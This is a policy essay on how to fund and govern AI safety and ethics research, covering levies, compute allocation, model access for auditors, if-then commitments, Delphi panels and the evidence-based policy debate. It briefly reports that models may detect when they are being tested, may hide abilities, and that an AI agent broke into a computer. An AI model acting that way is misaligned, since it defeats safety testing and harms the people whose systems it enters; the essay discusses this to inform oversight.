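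The genome programme avoided this problem by starting small. It still made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, according to *Adapt or perish*, a history of the European programmes that followed. For an AI programme, one percent of a large developer's research budget would be ample to start with, and much of the early money would go to doctorates and training. Funders could raise the share as more people became qualified, but starting slowly is a disadvantage if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace.

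### Public budget, levy or gift

Public funding is the easiest to defend as independent of AI companies, and elected representatives can be held to account for it. They can also cut it, as the NSF grant terminations showed. Donors act faster, but they choose the research topics, and their gifts may depend on AI companies' share prices.

Company pledges are even weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its share.

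A levy would legally require companies to pay, and public officials would decide how to spend the money. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling operators' voluntary donations for research, prevention and treatment with a compulsory levy. An AI levy could tax revenue, research spending or chips. Research spending is a poor choice because companies could relabel it as other spending, and because the levy would tax safety research too. Chips are easier to count. The economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research.

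The burden of safety work also depends on what a company gives up to do it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that initially uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. If a regulator wants the safety share doubled to 10 percent and the company takes the computing from customers, they lose a ninth of what they had, but new models arrive on time.

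If capability research gives up this tenth of its computing, it slows by only about 5 percent. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing it uses, and the square root of 45/50 is about 0.95. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new ability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research would release once it finished. How much that delay matters depends on how much of the released computing customers could use.

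In Gan's main scenario, it is better to take the computing from customers if they would have more than 63.5 percent of all computing after the research is finished. Below that, some should come from capability research as well. The answer also changes if capability research starts with a larger share, because taking five percentage points from it then causes less delay. Gan reads one company's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than paying customers, which makes capability research the better source.

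Taking the computing for safety research from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, as Gan makes clear, and so is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. The comparison of who should pay is more useful than the probabilities, because it shows that a levy passed on to customers and a limit on capability research could lead to the same amount of safety work at different costs.

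### Who chooses the projects and who can see the models

Academic reviewers are slower than a donor's staff but more independent. They may, however, favour people like themselves, as the first genome ethics grants suggest. Companies understand the technology best but also have the most to lose from some of the findings. The reasonable compromise is to let companies advise on a project's technical feasibility but not vote.

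Guston and Daemmrich add that NSF has trouble finding suitable reviewers for new interdisciplinary subjects. They suggest trying ethics requirements in a few programmes before extending them. Technical grants could also depend on an ethics review like Stanford's. According to Stanford HAI, that review had involved more than 250 researchers by late 2024.

Money is of limited use to researchers who can't examine the models. Questioning a chatbot through an ordinary subscription may not reveal why it gives a certain answer or what it could do after further training. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require "white-box" access, which lets outside auditors inspect a model's internal workings, from the start of its development. They also want auditors to be able to retrain the model to find hidden abilities. Researchers studying present harms often need other data, such as records of how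 people use a chatbot or which job applicants a system rejected.

Companies can fairly object that wider access increases the risk of theft and could expose customers' private conversations, but secure rooms and vetting would reduce both risks. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest social media platforms to study risks to society. Without such a law, researchers rely on companies' goodwill, which Britain's AI institute has found can fail quickly. A legislature that creates a levy should therefore create a right of access in the same law, because otherwise the levy may fund researchers who have little to study.

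### A recipient for the findings

The genome project's working group tried to make policy from inside a science agency until the conflict of 1996 ended that role. Dolan and colleagues question whether a genome institute's set-aside can produce science policy in the public interest at all. The same doubt would apply to an AI programme inside an agency that promotes AI, or to one whose board included AI companies.

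One solution is to have a separate office read the research and advise the legislature, and to require ministers by law to respond. Britain does this for climate change under the Climate Change Act 2008, which requires the government to respond to its independent advisers' progress reports. Ministers can still reject the advice, but they have to do so publicly.

An office this visible also attracts political opposition. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, whose studies had informed debates on genetic testing, among other subjects. Keeping the grants in a different institution would protect the research if politicians closed the advisory office. In genomics, the grants continued after the working group ended. The House bill calls for an account of how the academy would judge grantees' results, but doesn't assign anyone to act on them.

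### Present harms and future risks

A funder could put all the money into a single fund and support the best proposals. Bengio and colleagues favour working on both present and emerging risks, which they say often have similar causes and solutions. Incident reports, for example, can reveal both a biased hiring system and an AI agent that has broken into a computer. But with a single fund, the balance between present and emerging risks depends on who chooses the reviewers. Experts on loss of control may underrate a study of welfare decisions, while sociologists may dismiss a test for an ability that no model yet has.

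Dividing the budget into fixed shares for research on present harms and research on future systems would protect both, but it would encourage applicants to relabel their projects. Projects often fit both categories. Research on chatbots and suicide, for example, concerns a present harm and also how future systems might manipulate people. A minimum share for each category, perhaps a third, with the rest open to any proposal, would keep both funded without requiring officials to classify every project precisely. Any minimum would be arbitrary, but funders could revise it every few years based on which findings had proved useful.

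### If-then commitments

Researchers who study future risks must avoid treating a possibility as a certainty. One way is to decide in advance what evidence would justify action. In an if-then commitment, a company promises a particular safeguard if tests show that its model has a particular ability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until it can block such requests and protect the model from theft.

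Bengio and colleagues want companies to make detailed commitments of this kind, with outside scrutiny, until governments finish writing rules. They also want similar laws, with strict requirements that take effect if AI advances rapidly and relax if it slows. People who disagree about the speed of progress can support the same rule, because those who expect little progress expect it to impose little burden.

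The safeguard depends on reliable tests. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, since a different prompt or more training might bring it out. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a model's potential to detect that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on assessing safety, according to The Indian Express. Developers can respond by acting before the evidence is complete. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

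A company can also change its promise. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Many harms also have no capability that could serve as a trigger. Even a simple program can discriminate against job applicants, so the trigger has to be a measured effect on people, such as a large gap in rejection rates.

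A research programme can support both parts of a commitment by paying for independent tests and for designing safeguards before they are needed. It could also reserve some money for a subject and spend it only if a specified sign appears.

### Ethics readiness

The philosopher Eline de Jong has proposed matching the kind of ethics research to a technology's stage of development. *Ethics readiness of technology* (2025) builds on the nine technology readiness levels that NASA and other agencies use, which run from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. When a technology is immature, de Jong argues, ethicists know too little to assess its consequences and do better to study the meanings people attach to it, for instance in the promises and metaphors its promoters use. As the technology matures and its effects become clearer, they should turn to its consequences. She applies the scheme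 to quantum technologies.

For superintelligence, funders would then pay for something like Nordmann's vision assessment, and reserve detailed advice on legislation for systems close to use.

The scheme is harder to apply to AI than to a quantum sensor, because a single model can be mature as a writing assistant and experimental as a scientist working alone. Its abilities may also improve considerably with one update, leaving no time between stages. Funders would have to rate each use separately and revise the ratings often. Officials might also treat a low rating as a reason to postpone all work on consequences, which would bring back Collingridge's problem of learning about the harm too late. A low rating justifies keeping conclusions tentative, but not refusing to fund the research.

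### Delphi panels

When tests and experience can't answer a question, funders often consult experts. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep the most senior or talkative person from dominating. Experts answer questions anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organisers report where opinion has settled and where it has not.

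There is some evidence that the Delphi method works. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental studies in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual judgements in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The remaining comparisons were ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of how well Delphi groups would forecast a technology that does not yet exist.

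A panel's greatest weakness is its membership. Anonymity does not help if the organisers have chosen people who share the same assumptions, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of how courts or employers will behave. Experts may also move their forecasts towards the middle because others disagree, without having learned anything. The apparent consensus can then give a weak forecast more authority than it deserves.

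Conditional questions would make panels more useful. Organisers could ask what would happen to legal aid if AI could handle a routine case unsupervised, instead of asking when AI will replace most lawyers. They should invite lawyers and their clients as well as engineers, and publish the full range of answers with the reasons for them. If two groups still disagree after several rounds, a funder can pay for research on the point that divides them.

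### Whether to wait for evidence

Some researchers think governments should know more about AI's risks before they impose strict rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 open letter by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics, said that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing California's bill on catastrophic AI risk.

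A rule based on a mistaken forecast can burden small developers, protect large ones that can afford to comply, and fail to reduce the real danger. It may also be hard to repeal. The letter still called for more research and transparency. It also called for a plan that would match possible conditions, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable policies, much like an if-then commitment.

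Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but think governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before acting. A chatbot's wrong answers are easier to measure than a gradual loss of trust in public institutions, and nobody can have data on an event that has never happened. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. The paper also cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

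They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 regulatory goals include registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They compared six countries and the EU and found that all of them could do more to meet these goals.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the companies tried to cast doubt on it, whereas for some AI risks the evidence really is missing. The tobacco history shows that an industry may have bad reasons for asking governments to wait, but it doesn't show that a particular forecast is right. Casper and colleagues have a stronger point about who holds the evidence, because a government cannot sensibly wait for information that companies are free to withhold.

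Most supporters of the open letter could probably accept rules that require disclosure, so the remaining disagreement is about what to do while researchers gather evidence. A government loses little by waiting if the possible harm is reversible, such as harm from a poor writing tool in an office, but if the harm could be irreversible, some precautions are justified even when the evidence is thin.

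Rules that only produce evidence can also delay a decision. The EPA's 2017 rule on nanomaterials came thirteen years after Congress's act on nanotechnology took effect, and still required no new tests. A research programme could be used to cause the same delay, with each study followed by a call for another. Legislators can guard against this by setting a deadline to either adopt a rule or explain publicly why the evidence does not yet justify one.
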